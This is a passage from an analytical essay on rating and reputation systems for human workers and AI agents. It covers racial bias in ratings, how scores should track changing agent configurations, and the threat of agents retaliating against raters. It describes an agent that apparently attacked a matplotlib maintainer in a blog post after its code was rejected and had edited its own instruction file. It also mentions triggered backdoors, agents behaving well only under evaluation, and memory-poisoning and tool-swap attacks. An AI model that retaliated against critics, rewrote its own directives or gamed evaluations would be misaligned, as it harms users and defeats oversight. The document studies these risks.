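Such a threat would be more credible than a human seller's. A seller must decide each time whether retaliation is worth the effort, and buyers can hope that she won't bother. A programmed rule applies every time and takes almost no effort to run, so *q* is close to 1 for users who know about it. Merely suspecting that such a rule exists can be enough to deter other users from rating honestly.

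A smaller suspicion of retaliation is enough to silence a user who depends on the service. Suppose reporting a failure is still worth 2 points to a user, but a low user score would make her lose 50 because she runs her company's accounts through the agent. She will stay silent if she thinks the chance of retaliation is above 4%. Even an operator with no rule that penalizes reports might receive almost no complaints from its most dependent customers.

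Simultaneous reveal would protect users of AI agents less well than it protects users of Airbnb. Airbnb is a third party, so it can withhold the guest's and host's reviews from each other. If the operator of an AI agent also collects the ratings, it can read them at any time, and hiding them from the agent achieves little. An agent can also guess at a rating from the conversation, for example when a user has asked for a refund twice, much as the sellers in the laboratory could guess that a complaint was coming.

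Repeated dealings weaken the protection further. A traveller may never stay with the same host again, so it matters little that the host eventually reads the review. Someone who uses an AI agent every day would be using it again right after the reveal, and the agent could have Monday's rating in memory when it starts Tuesday's task.

### The maintainer and the software agent

In February 2026, an agent appears to have retaliated against someone without being explicitly told to. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who wrote about the exchange that week, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

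The account seems to have belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate their own agents. Shambaugh examined its activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his site, The Shamblog. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the 1,100-word attack appeared eight hours into that period. The agent later posted an apology.

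Someone then came forward anonymously as the operator and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. This person described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instruction file included directions not to "stand down" when it was right and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about standing down had appeared.

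Nobody has confirmed the operator's account. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had passed off their own posts as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

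If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, general instructions to be combative were enough to produce something that works like retaliation, without any rule about punishing critics. If the operator ordered the attack, the case shows how easily a person can retaliate through an agent. Either way, a single incident can't show how often agents do this, or whether other maintainers have become more reluctant to reject an agent's code. The incident also involved no ratings, and it did not silence Shambaugh, who published a detailed reply the same day.

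Simultaneous reveal would not have helped him. A maintainer has to tell contributors that he has rejected their work, and this agent responded on its own website, outside any system a platform could redesign. Hidden ratings protect people only when nothing else would provoke retaliation and the other party can't work out who gave the rating.

### Which remedies carry over

The anonymous average, as used in eBay's detailed ratings, is the most promising remedy for a service that people use repeatedly, because it continues to protect them after the task is over. It would need some changes for rating AI agents, which could work out individual scores from changes in the average. If an average over ten ratings falls from 4.80 to 4.45 when an eleventh arrives, the new rating must be one star, because 11 × 4.45 − 10 × 4.80 is about 1. Human sellers on eBay seem not to have identified buyers in this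 way, but an agent could do the subtraction after every task. The platform would have to add ratings in batches, and an independent body would have to hold the individual scores so that the agent's operator couldn't look them up.

Anonymity also makes complaints less useful. An operator can't do much with a one-star rating on its own. To fix the fault, it needs details, such as that the agent deleted a particular spreadsheet on a particular afternoon, and those details identify the user. Users could choose whether to include them, but those who depend most on the agent might still leave them out.

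Simultaneous reveal suits occasional dealings, such as a single purchase from a shop's sales agent, if someone other than the shop holds the ratings. But Airbnb's 14-day deadline would be too long. Bolton and colleagues point out that a dishonest seller can withhold his own rating to delay publication of the buyer's, and keep cheating people until the deadline. An agent could complete many thousands of tasks in that time. A deadline of a few hours would limit the harm, but some faults in an agent's work take weeks to appear, so users would need to be able to add to a rating later.

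eBay's 2008 rule is the simplest to copy and has the best evidence of improving what customers actually received. If agents can't give users bad ratings, users have no low score to fear. An operator that needs protection from fraud or abuse could still keep logs of what users asked for, as long as the rating a user gave plays no part in how it treats them afterwards.

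## Discrimination by the people who give ratings

Prejudiced customers can rate two people differently for the same work, even when they neither fear retaliation nor want to be kind. A customer may give a Black electrician four stars for a repair that would have earned a white electrician five. People can also discriminate before there is anything to rate, as when an Airbnb host turns a guest away because of his name. And a platform may dismiss a driver because prejudiced passengers lowered his average rating, even if nobody at the company shares their prejudice. These problems need different remedies, and ratings seem to reduce the second one.

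### Lower scores for the same work

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles studied a platform for home services in the United States and Canada. Their data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. About 85% of ratings were five stars, and white workers averaged 4.79 stars while non-white workers averaged 4.72. The gap was small, but the platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

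A gap in average ratings doesn't prove prejudice, since one group might have done better work. The researchers therefore also ran online experiments in which participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale.

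*Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, by Hannák, Wagner and colleagues, reports a similar pattern on two other sites. In late 2015 the researchers collected the profiles of 3,707 workers on TaskRabbit, where people hire help with errands and housework, and 9,788 on Fiverr, which sells online work such as logo design. Neither site recorded race, so the researchers paid people to judge it from profile photos, which customers also see. Among workers with similar experience, those who looked Black had lower ratings on both sites. On Fiverr, the median rating was 4.6 for Black workers and 4.8 for white workers, and Black workers had 38% fewer reviews.

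The results for gender were less consistent. Women had slightly higher ratings than men on Fiverr. On TaskRabbit, their ratings did not differ significantly from men's, but they had about 10% fewer reviews. The researchers could not see how good anyone's work was, so their results show a correlation but not its cause. For offline work, Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes a study of an American restaurant chain with evidence that customers may discriminate against staff by race and gender.

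Biased scores can also affect which workers customers see. In TaskRabbit's search results, Black men tended to appear lower than white men. Hannák and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone designed the algorithm to do this, and suggest that it learned from customers' ratings and clicks. That explanation is incomplete, because Black women tended to appear higher than white women, and the pattern varied by city.

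### Replacing stars with thumbs

The home-services platform that Botelho's team studied later replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. The racial gaps in ratings and pay disappeared. According to Rice Business, this happened for new workers, who presumably had no star ratings in their records. It reports that 95.9% of ratings were positive for white workers and 95.4% for non-white workers. Another change on the platform at the same time could explain the result only if it helped non-white workers in particular.

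Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose that 100 satisfied customers all give a white worker five stars, while seven out of 100 equally satisfied customers give a non-white worker four stars instead of five. The averages are 5.00 and 4.93, the same 0.07-star gap as on the platform. With a thumbs up or down, both workers get 100 out of 100, because customers can't make a small deduction.

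The researchers think that replacing five stars with thumbs also changes what customers consider, from how good the worker was to only whether the work was good or bad. To test this, they kept the five-star scale in one experiment but told some participants to focus on whether the performance was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racist beliefs, those given this instruction rated non-white workers more favourably than those who were not. DeCelles calls this "the most interesting discovery" in the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*. The result suggests that a platform could keep its stars and reword the question.

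Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings can't help when a customer is prejudiced enough to call good work bad, and they may make things worse, since a thumbs down does more damage than a missing star. TaskRabbit already used thumbs when Hannák and colleagues collected their data, and Black workers there still averaged 97% positive ratings, against 98% for white workers. The median worker in each group had a perfect record. But TaskRabbit awarded its "Elite" label to active workers with 98% positive reviews, so one percentage point could matter to a worker near that threshold. The home-services study covered only men, and its researchers want others to replicate it.

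A coarser scale also makes it harder to find the best workers. By the formula used earlier for two AI agents, a platform would need about 1,860 ratings of each worker to distinguish one with 96% thumbs up from one with 94%, and few plumbers will ever collect that many. Botelho's team replies that five-star scores didn't measure small differences in quality well either. They suggest that platforms needing more detail use several yes-or-no questions on well-defined points. For a plumber, these might be whether he came on time and whether the tap still drips.

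This advice conflicts with one remedy for rating inflation, Garg and Johari's scales with extra grades of praise. Those grades may give a mildly prejudiced client more ways to mark someone down slightly. A platform that adopted such a scale would need to check whether it widened the rating gaps between groups.

Software could also ask raters to reconsider unfair reviews. Northeastern University's *Reputation Agent* describes a tool that does this when it detects that a reviewer has blamed a worker for something outside the worker's control, such as a traffic jam. The tool would probably be worse at detecting prejudice, because few people write that they took off a star because of someone's race.

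### Choosing whom to deal with

Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, tested whether Airbnb hosts discriminate by race before a stay. In July 2015 they sent about 6,400 requests to hosts in five American cities from 20 accounts that were identical except for the guest's name. Hosts accepted about 50% of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42% from those with distinctively African American names. The researchers acknowledge that the names may also have suggested social class.

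The gap appeared among both Black and white hosts, and among both hosts with several properties and those who shared their home. But it disappeared among hosts whose reviews showed a recent Black guest, which Edelman and colleagues take as a sign that only some hosts discriminate. They estimate that a host gave up $65–100 in revenue by rejecting a Black guest, so the lost revenue alone did not stop the discrimination.

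What a platform shows, and when, affects where discrimination appears. In *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2020) sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides in Boston, using accounts with randomly assigned African American-sounding or white-sounding names. Uber drivers saw the name only after accepting a ride, and they were twice as likely to cancel on passengers with African American-sounding names. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and it had no effect on cancellations. Lyft drivers may still have discriminated, because they could decline a request instead of accepting and then cancelling it.

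The extra cancellations did not make passengers wait measurably longer for an Uber. Taxis may be worse. *No matter what the name, we're all the same* summarises a study by Brown that found more cancellations and longer waits for Black taxi riders.

A platform that looked only at its ratings would miss all of this, because the rejected guest never stays with the host and Uber does not collect ratings for cancelled trips. To find such discrimination, the platform would have to examine requests and refusals.

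Ratings can also reduce discrimination. Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang ran four experiments with 1,801 Airbnb hosts, reported in *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*. In the first, when guests had no reviews, hosts accepted 47.9% of requests from guests with white-sounding names and 28.8% from guests with African American-sounding names. When each guest had one positive review, hosts accepted 56.2% and 58.1% respectively, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute.

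One explanation is that hosts who know nothing about a guest may rely on racial stereotypes, and a review saying he left the flat tidy gives them better information to judge him by. The other experiments partly support this. Guests who described themselves as neat and friendly still faced a gap of 12.8 percentage points, so hosts seem to have wanted evidence from someone else. There was also no statistically clear gap when guests had a review that was not positive.

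But a blank review, which contains no information about tidiness, also significantly reduced discrimination. It shows that another host accepted the guest, and perhaps that nothing went badly enough to complain about. Hosts may have taken this as reassurance, or as a sign that other hosts accept guests of any race. The experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The evidence that the gap vanishes is also weaker than the evidence that it shrinks. If the four experiments were about the same size, each had only about 110 hosts for each combination of race and review. The margin of error on a gap would then be about 13 percentage points, wider than the eight-point gap that Edelman and colleagues found.

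A guest still has to get a first review. At the acceptance rates in the first experiment, a guest with a white-sounding name would need about two requests on average to find a host, and a guest with an African American-sounding name would need about three and a half. Cui, Li and Zhang suggest that platforms remind or reward people for reviewing first-time users. For AI agents that deal with strangers, this is an argument for keeping some record of users, provided the judgments in it are fair.

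### When the platform acts on the scores

On Airbnb, biased scores mislead other users, who then make their own choices. Uber itself uses drivers' scores to decide who keeps working. Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues (2016) argue in *Discriminating Tastes* that this lets customers' prejudices bypass employment law.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to dismiss a Black waiter because diners prefer white ones, as OnLabor explains. But suppose diners express that preference by giving Black waiters slightly lower ratings, and the employer dismisses everyone whose average is below 4.6. A Black waiter can then lose the job because of the diners' racial preference, even though the manager applies the same rule to everyone and never considers race.

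A cutoff can greatly magnify a small bias. Suppose white drivers average 4.79 stars and non-white drivers 4.72, the same averages as on the home-services platform, and individual averages in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 3% of white drivers and 12% of non-white drivers would fall below a cutoff of 4.6. A gap of 0.07 stars that no passenger would notice would make non-white drivers four times as likely to lose their work.

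Title VII does cover neutral rules that harm one group more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. But Rosenblat and colleagues expected such a claim against Uber to fail. The law protects employees, and Uber classifies its drivers as independent contractors. Even if a court treated them as employees, Uber could argue that ratings measure how well drivers do the job and that it has no other practical way to supervise so many people. The drivers could respond by proposing a less discriminatory method, but they would need data to show that it worked. They would also need data that Uber holds to prove the harm in the first place.

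This is an argument about what the law would allow. Rosenblat and colleagues had no ratings broken down by race, and they call it an open question whether Uber's passengers rate minority drivers less generously. The later evidence from home services makes this more plausible but doesn't settle the question for ride-hailing, where people rate different things.

Laws other than Title VII might also apply. Some state laws may protect contractors, and Zatz, a law professor at UCLA, points out that other bodies of law besides employment law regulate work. Cunningham-Parmeter still sees a gap in the law, and warns in *Discrimination by Algorithm* that customer ratings could undermine basic protections for workers unless the law adapts.

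As a first remedy, Rosenblat and colleagues suggest that platforms track ratings and dismissals by race and publish the results. Platforms could also ask for a reason with every low rating, or check ratings against other evidence, such as phone data on speeding. If a passenger gives one star for dangerous driving and the phone data show a smooth trip, the platform could discard the rating. But phone data can't confirm or refute a complaint that the driver was unfriendly, and drivers would have to accept closer surveillance.

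### Agents with voices and faces

An AI agent has no race or sex, and employment law does not protect it. But operators give agents names, voices and sometimes faces, and users may react to these as they do to people's. There is little evidence on this so far from ratings on real platforms, but laboratory studies suggest that such reactions exist and are hard to predict.

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, ran two experiments with 2,505 people in total. Participants played an online team game, and then an AI manager appeared to choose the best player for a bonus, though the choice was actually random. In the first experiment, participants read a short description that called the manager "he", "she" or neither. This made no significant difference to how fair, competent or trustworthy they found it. In the second, they saw a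 face instead, and they rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, particularly after good news.

That is roughly the opposite of Cui and Yasseri's earlier result, in which people who missed out reacted worse to the female AI manager. An operator can't safely assume from these results that either gender will score higher.

Winning the bonus affected ratings much more than the manager's gender did. In the text experiment, it explained about 6% of the variation in competence ratings, roughly ten times as much as whether the manager was described as capable or hesitant. People who had lost a random draw rated the manager as less competent. An agent that has to refuse refunds may therefore get worse scores than one that grants them, regardless of how it sounds.

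An agent's assigned gender can also affect how people treat it before they rate it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play a game in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. Participants were more likely to exploit AI partners labelled female, and to distrust AI partners labelled male, than human partners with the same labels.

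Accents are even harder to study, because many other things change with them. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning*, Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) gave 33 teachers in small groups the same AI agent with a British, Indian or African American accent. The underlying model received no information about the accent. Survey scores for the agent's competence, manners and personality did not differ significantly between accents, but with about ten teachers or fewer per accent, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

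Groups whose agent had a British voice mostly used it as a tool, while groups with the other two voices more readily treated it as a member of the group. A different researcher supervised each accent, so the supervisor could account for some of the difference.

### Testing the same agent under different voices

Operators have a reason to try several voices and keep the one with the best ratings. If users mark down an Indian accent, the operator can drop it without intending to discriminate, much as Uber could dismiss drivers whom passengers rate poorly because of their race. No worker loses a job when an operator drops a synthetic voice, but if many operators did this, users might mostly hear expert advice in the accents they already associate with expertise.

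Letting users pick the voice doesn't avoid the problem. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes the design of an AI facilitator for live events and points out that if two agents differ only in voice, people can choose between them only by apparent gender. If each voice instead has its own personality, a designer might make the female-sounding agent the more deferential one.

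Bias in ratings is easier to measure for agents than for people. A platform can't change a driver's race between trips, so it can never be sure that two drivers gave equally good rides. But it can randomly vary the same agent's voice across users and compare the scores. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, it would take about 1,150 ratings per voice to detect a gap of 0.07 stars, which a busy agent could collect quickly. The platform could then correct the scores or remove the voice.

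But some of the gap might come from the work itself. If users treat an agent as a tool because of its accent, they may give it less information and get worse results. Voice software may also produce some accents less well than others. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) examines synthetic voices in a range of English accents and warns that synthetic voice services may favour some speakers over others. A user who gives a low score because she couldn't understand the agent is rating it honestly.

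### People rated beside agents

The simplest way to protect an agent from this kind of bias is to give it a logo and no human features. On Fiverr, 29% of workers used a picture that did not show a person, often an advertisement for their service. Their median rating was 4.8, the same as for white workers and above the 4.6 for Black workers. Workers with no picture did much worse, perhaps because customers assumed that a seller with an empty profile was careless or inactive.

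An AI agent with a logo might therefore escape a penalty that Black freelancers still face. If all of them did equally good work, the agent would rank level with white freelancers and above Black ones, and Black freelancers would lose the most business to it. Clients' sympathy for human workers could offset this, but only if they sympathize equally with all of them. A site could hide photos and names until after the sale, as Rosenblat and colleagues suggest for services where people don't meet in person. If it did so for every seller, customers would have no reason to distrust one without a picture.

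Hiding photos would not correct existing ratings. An AI agent hiring a plumber may never see what the candidates look like, but if it sorts them by average rating, a difference of 0.07 stars can decide who gets the job.

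## What a rating attaches to when the AI behind it can change

Unlike an Uber driver's score, which belongs to one person, an AI agent's score is attached to a name. When the operator changes the model, the instructions or another part of the configuration behind that name, the old ratings stay on display unless somebody removes them.

Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, files and tools, are an existing example. Users have been able to rate them since February 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT Release Notes*, and each one has a page showing its rating and number of conversations. Builders can edit a GPT after publishing it. They can also recommend a model, but users can switch to another, as 9to5Mac reported, so one average rating can combine opinions of several models. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, GPTs that used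 them moved automatically to newer ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, doesn't mention any change to those GPTs' ratings. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs too, and its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for affected Enterprise customers.

### How long an old score lasts

Suppose an agent has 1,000 ratings, 95% of them positive. Its operator swaps the model for a cheaper one, and the share of satisfied users drops to 70%. After 100 more ratings, the agent has 950 + 70 = 1,020 positive ratings out of 1,100, so its displayed score is still 92.7%. Someone who reads that score will expect about one failure in 14 tasks, but the agent now fails at nearly one in three.

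After *n* new ratings, the displayed score is too high by

25 × 1,000 / (1,000 + *n*) percentage points.

The error falls to five points only after 4,000 new ratings, and by then the agent has let down 1,200 of the people who rated it. A longer record takes longer to correct. If the agent had started with 10,000 ratings, its score after 100 new ones would be 94.8%.

Averaging only recent ratings helps. With a window of 500 ratings, like Uber's, the score would be 90% after 100 new ratings and accurate after 500. A shorter window catches up faster but is noisier. With a window of 100 ratings, an agent that never changes and satisfies 95% of users would typically score anywhere from 91% to 99%.

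A platform that knows the date of the swap can do much better by separating the ratings from before and after. If only 14 of the first 20 ratings after the swap are positive, something is almost certainly wrong, because an agent that still satisfied 95% of its users would do that badly in only about one in 3,000 batches of 20.

The lag also hurts agents that improve. If a new model raises the true rate from 70% to 95%, the score after 100 more ratings is only 72.3%, and the operator would rather start again with no ratings. Given the choice, operators would keep the old record after a downgrade and drop it after an upgrade, so the platform has to decide when a record carries over.

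### The case against reputation for agents

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to agents built on language models, which they see as a much deeper problem than averages that update slowly.

Hu and colleagues start their argument by describing reputation as a loop. People observe and rate someone's behaviour, the ratings bring that person more or less work, and the work produces more behaviour to rate. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that this loop needs, then describe four features of agents that undermine those conditions.

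An agent is made of parts, and someone can replace each one separately. Its persona, the character it presents, depends heavily on its instructions. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. An agent's memory is also detachable, because the model's weights (the numbers set in training) stay fixed while it is in use, so anything it retains between sessions sits in outside storage that other people can edit. Hu and colleagues also cite an attack in which researchers planted false memories with 98.2% success just by sending the agent queries. Agents are also easy to copy, replace or delete.

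| Condition | How agents fail to meet it, on this argument |
|---|---|
| Persistent identity | An operator can replace every part and keep the name |
| Behavioural continuity | A new prompt or model changes how the agent behaves |
| Repeated interaction | The agent behind the name may be different next time |
| Memory | An operator can erase or edit what the agent remembers |
| Observable behaviour | An agent may behave well under evaluation and badly elsewhere |
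| Sensitivity to sanctions | A bad rating doesn't hurt it or change its weights |
| Costly identity | A fresh copy costs almost nothing |
| Learning from others' punishment | Agents with separate memories don't learn from one another's fate |

Hu and colleagues argue that people meet these conditions because their bodies persist, suffer and can't be easily duplicated. They compare an agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases. Hu and colleagues think assigning it to agents is even harder because agents don't even have a shared body.

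An agent's record can stop being a reliable guide to behaviour in three ways. An operator can change the configuration and keep the name, as in the example above. An operator can also abandon a name with a bad record and return under a new one, which is known as whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that when this is easy enough, reputation alone may fail to deter misbehaviour. Finally, someone can copy a trusted agent, for instance by sending it many queries and training another model to imitate the answers. They can modify the copy and profit from its resemblance to the original.

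Hu and colleagues would replace ratings with controls that act before or while harm occurs. Platforms would verify each agent's configuration, monitor its actions in real time, and automatically restrict it or shut it down if it departed from its specification.

### Testing the premises

The eight conditions may all be necessary for the whole loop, but ratings can be useful without it, as film ratings are. A rating can help a user choose an agent only if the agent's name stays attached to roughly the same behaviour and users can see that behaviour. Sensitivity to sanctions and learning from others' punishment matter only if the rating is also meant to discipline.

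Hu and colleagues partly concede this. They distinguish trust in someone's character from reliance on statistical regularities, and write that changes in an agent's behaviour "degrade" the latter. But the degradation can be small. An agent that changes twice a year and completes 10,000 tasks a week could still have a very informative record.

Their best reply is that a record can mislead even when the agent stays the same. They cite experiments in which models were trained to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and safety training did not remove this behaviour. An agent could collect thousands of good ratings on small purchases and then misuse the first large one. This is a good reason not to let a record of low-value work qualify an agent for high-value work, but a weaker reason to ignore the record when the next task is another small purchase.

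The danger from copies seems smaller than the danger from swaps. A copy under a new name has no ratings, so it gains trust only if users notice the resemblance or believe what its operator tells them. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving every copy its own identifier, because a copy is a separate instance that diverges from the original over time. Copying also makes ratings more useful in one respect. Until the copies diverge, one user's experience with any of them is evidence about all of them, whereas a driver's rating is evidence only about that driver.

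Companies are a counterexample to the idea that reputation needs a body. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that a corporation persists even if every part of it is replaced. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation rests on people: shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. That is true, but it weakens their conclusion, because many AI agents also have a company behind them that can lose money.

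The speed at which agents can change deserves more attention. A restaurant that replaces one cook a year keeps its recipes and habits, so last year's reviews are still somewhat useful to diners. An agent's operator can replace the entire underlying model between two tasks, so earlier ratings may no longer describe how the agent performs.

Product ratings also carry over to new versions. The software company monday.com scores apps in its marketplace by averaging paying customers' ratings over each app's lifetime, according to its developer guide, *Ratings and reviews*. Hu and colleagues reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and that their products are materially stable. That reply works for kettles but not for apps, which developers update all the time. Still, marketplaces' use of lifetime averages doesn't make those averages accurate. An app that gets worse will keep its good score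 for a while, as the agent in the example did.

Attaching the reputation to the operator is the simplest response to Hu and colleagues, and they accept that it works for today's commercial services, which have an identifiable company behind them. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain will be blamed for things they could barely control. Some agents, such as those that hold their own digital wallets and pay for their own computing, may eventually have nobody behind them.

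Finding the person responsible for an agent can already be hard. The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, for example, has stayed anonymous. But a platform can refuse to list any agent without a verified operator, so this difficulty limits where ratings can work without ruling them out.

Hu and colleagues recommend that a platform re-evaluate an agent and reset its reputation when its configuration changes. This is in tension with their argument against reputation scores, because a reset makes sense only if the reputation was informative before the change. Their argument is strong when scores follow only a name on an open network, but much weaker when a platform checks what is behind the name.

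### Five things a score could describe

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems. An instance is roughly one chat session with one user. Its identifier would have one part for the system and one for the instance, and could link to test results, certificates and past incidents. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

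Hu and colleagues object that aircraft are physically stable and need recertification after modifications, while an agent can change silently. The identifier, they say, labels the container without verifying the contents. This objection is only partly fair, because Chan and colleagues say that the system's part of the identifier should change if the underlying model does. A fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on new data, would also get a new identifier linked to the old one. If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each would get an identifier linked to the original.

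Users still have to trust whoever issues the identifiers. Through dishonesty or neglect, a company might swap a model and leave the old identifier in place. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the system.

They would also allow incident records to cover a single instance, a user, one version of a system or all its versions. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, separates the model family, the deployed version, the agent built around it and the operator. For ratings, the main options are these:

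| Score attached to | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Shows which copy caused a problem | Most instances end before they collect many ratings |
| Configuration | Describes what the next user will get | Each reset leaves fewer ratings to go on |
| Model | Collects ratings quickly from many products | Ignores instructions and tools |
| Product | Has a name that users recognise and a long record | Can outlast the agent that earned it |
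| Operator | Survives swaps and falls on someone who can fix the agent | Can hide a bad agent among good ones |

An imaginary case by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, shows why a score for each instance would be of little use to customers. A man accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up his internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network. Investigators would badly want to know which one. But the man dealt with a single app, and some of the AIs no longer exist, so rating each one wouldn't help the next customer.

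A score for the model has the opposite problem, because a careful travel agent and a careless one could easily share a model and would then share its score. Hu and colleagues cite a survey in which most agents relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Operator scores can hide bad agents. Suppose a company runs ten equally busy agents. Nine satisfy 98% of users and the tenth satisfies 70%. The company's average is 95.2%, so someone about to use the tenth agent can't tell from the company's score that it is worse than the others.

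Arbel and colleagues propose an entity between an agent and an operator, a new kind of company that people own and AIs run. The company is meant to provide both "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a responsible person, and "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. An AI would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend the company's money. Ratings could then attach to the company, however often its AIs changed.

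They expect companies that give control to unreliable AIs to run out of money, so that those with consistent goals survive. The prediction concerns a legal form that doesn't exist yet. Even if it is right, customers would bear some of the losses while the bad companies failed.

### Checking what is behind the name

For most users, the configuration is what matters. A platform can tie a score to it with a hash, a short code calculated from a file or piece of text. Changing even one letter of the agent's instructions changes the hash. The platform stores the hash of the registered configuration and compares it with the current configuration's hash before the agent starts work.

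*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a prototype that checks the model, the code of a search tool and the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. Before the researchers added these checks, none of the attempts to swap the model were stopped, while 81% of the attempts to replace the tool with a poisoned version were. The model refused to follow a replacement prompt 27% of the time. With the checks, the prototype stopped all three kinds of attempt every time.

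Those tests concern tampering with an approved configuration, but an operator who wants to deceive users could also tamper with the tests unless they run somewhere the operator doesn't control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for agents, describes methods that use secure hardware to link test results to the model that is actually answering. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator keep a registered program secret while proving that it ran. It treats the program itself as the agent's identity, so any modified version no longer matches the registered one.

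Many agents use a model rented from another company, and their own files contain only the model's name. Duke University offers its developers a name, "duke-current", that it redirects to newer models as old ones are retired. This saves developers from updating their applications, but an application's settings, and their hash, stay the same when its model changes. To detect the change, a platform would need evidence from whoever runs the model.

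The tools an AI agent uses can also change after it is rated. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes hashing an open-source tool's code but only the public description of a closed one, so the company behind a closed tool could rewrite its code without changing the hash.

### How small a change should reset the score

Hu and colleagues want ratings to reset after any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory, though they acknowledge that how finely to distinguish versions is an open problem. Taken literally, their rule would make ratings useless for an agent that remembers its work, because its memory changes with every task and it would never accumulate more than one rating.

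Zhou separates what an agent can do from what it is told. A change of model or tools voids the agent's credential until a person reauthorises it, but new memories and instructions from users do not. This rule also covers tools an agent picks up while running. Zhou says Lin and colleagues' check would miss these because the program stays the same. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, would make earlier evidence expire when the version changes. Evidence would also expire after a set period, such as 30 days, in case an agent's reliability changes without notice.

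Changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show how hard it is to choose a rule. In early 2026 users complained that the agent had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it on every turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop.

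None of these changes replaced the model or its tools, so the credential would apparently have stayed valid throughout under Zhou's rule. A check on the system prompt would have detected only the April change. Hashing the whole program would have detected the March bug as well, but it would also have flagged every new version. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April. If each number was a release and each release reset the score, a set of ratings would have lasted 16 hours on average.

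The size of an edit is evidently a poor guide to its effect. Two sentences in a prompt did measurable harm that several weeks of internal testing before the release had not found. Anthropic says that users' reports helped it find the problems, but that it could not easily distinguish early reports from normal variation in feedback. A fall in ratings would have been hard to distinguish too, because by the formula used earlier to compare two agents, detecting a fall from 95% to 92% takes about 1,055 ratings of each version.

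Strict resets could also discourage repairs. An operator with 1,000 good ratings might leave a security hole open if fixing it meant starting again with no ratings.

A partial reset would avoid some of this. The platform could treat the old record as if it contained only *w* ratings:

score = (*w* × old score + new positive ratings) / (*w* + new ratings).

With *w* = 1,000, the agent in the first example keeps its full record and shows 92.7% after 100 new ratings. A complete reset, with *w* = 0, gives the accurate 70%, but the score would drop to zero if the first new rating were negative. With *w* = 50, that first negative rating would lower the score only to 93.1%, and after 100 ratings the score would be 78.3%.

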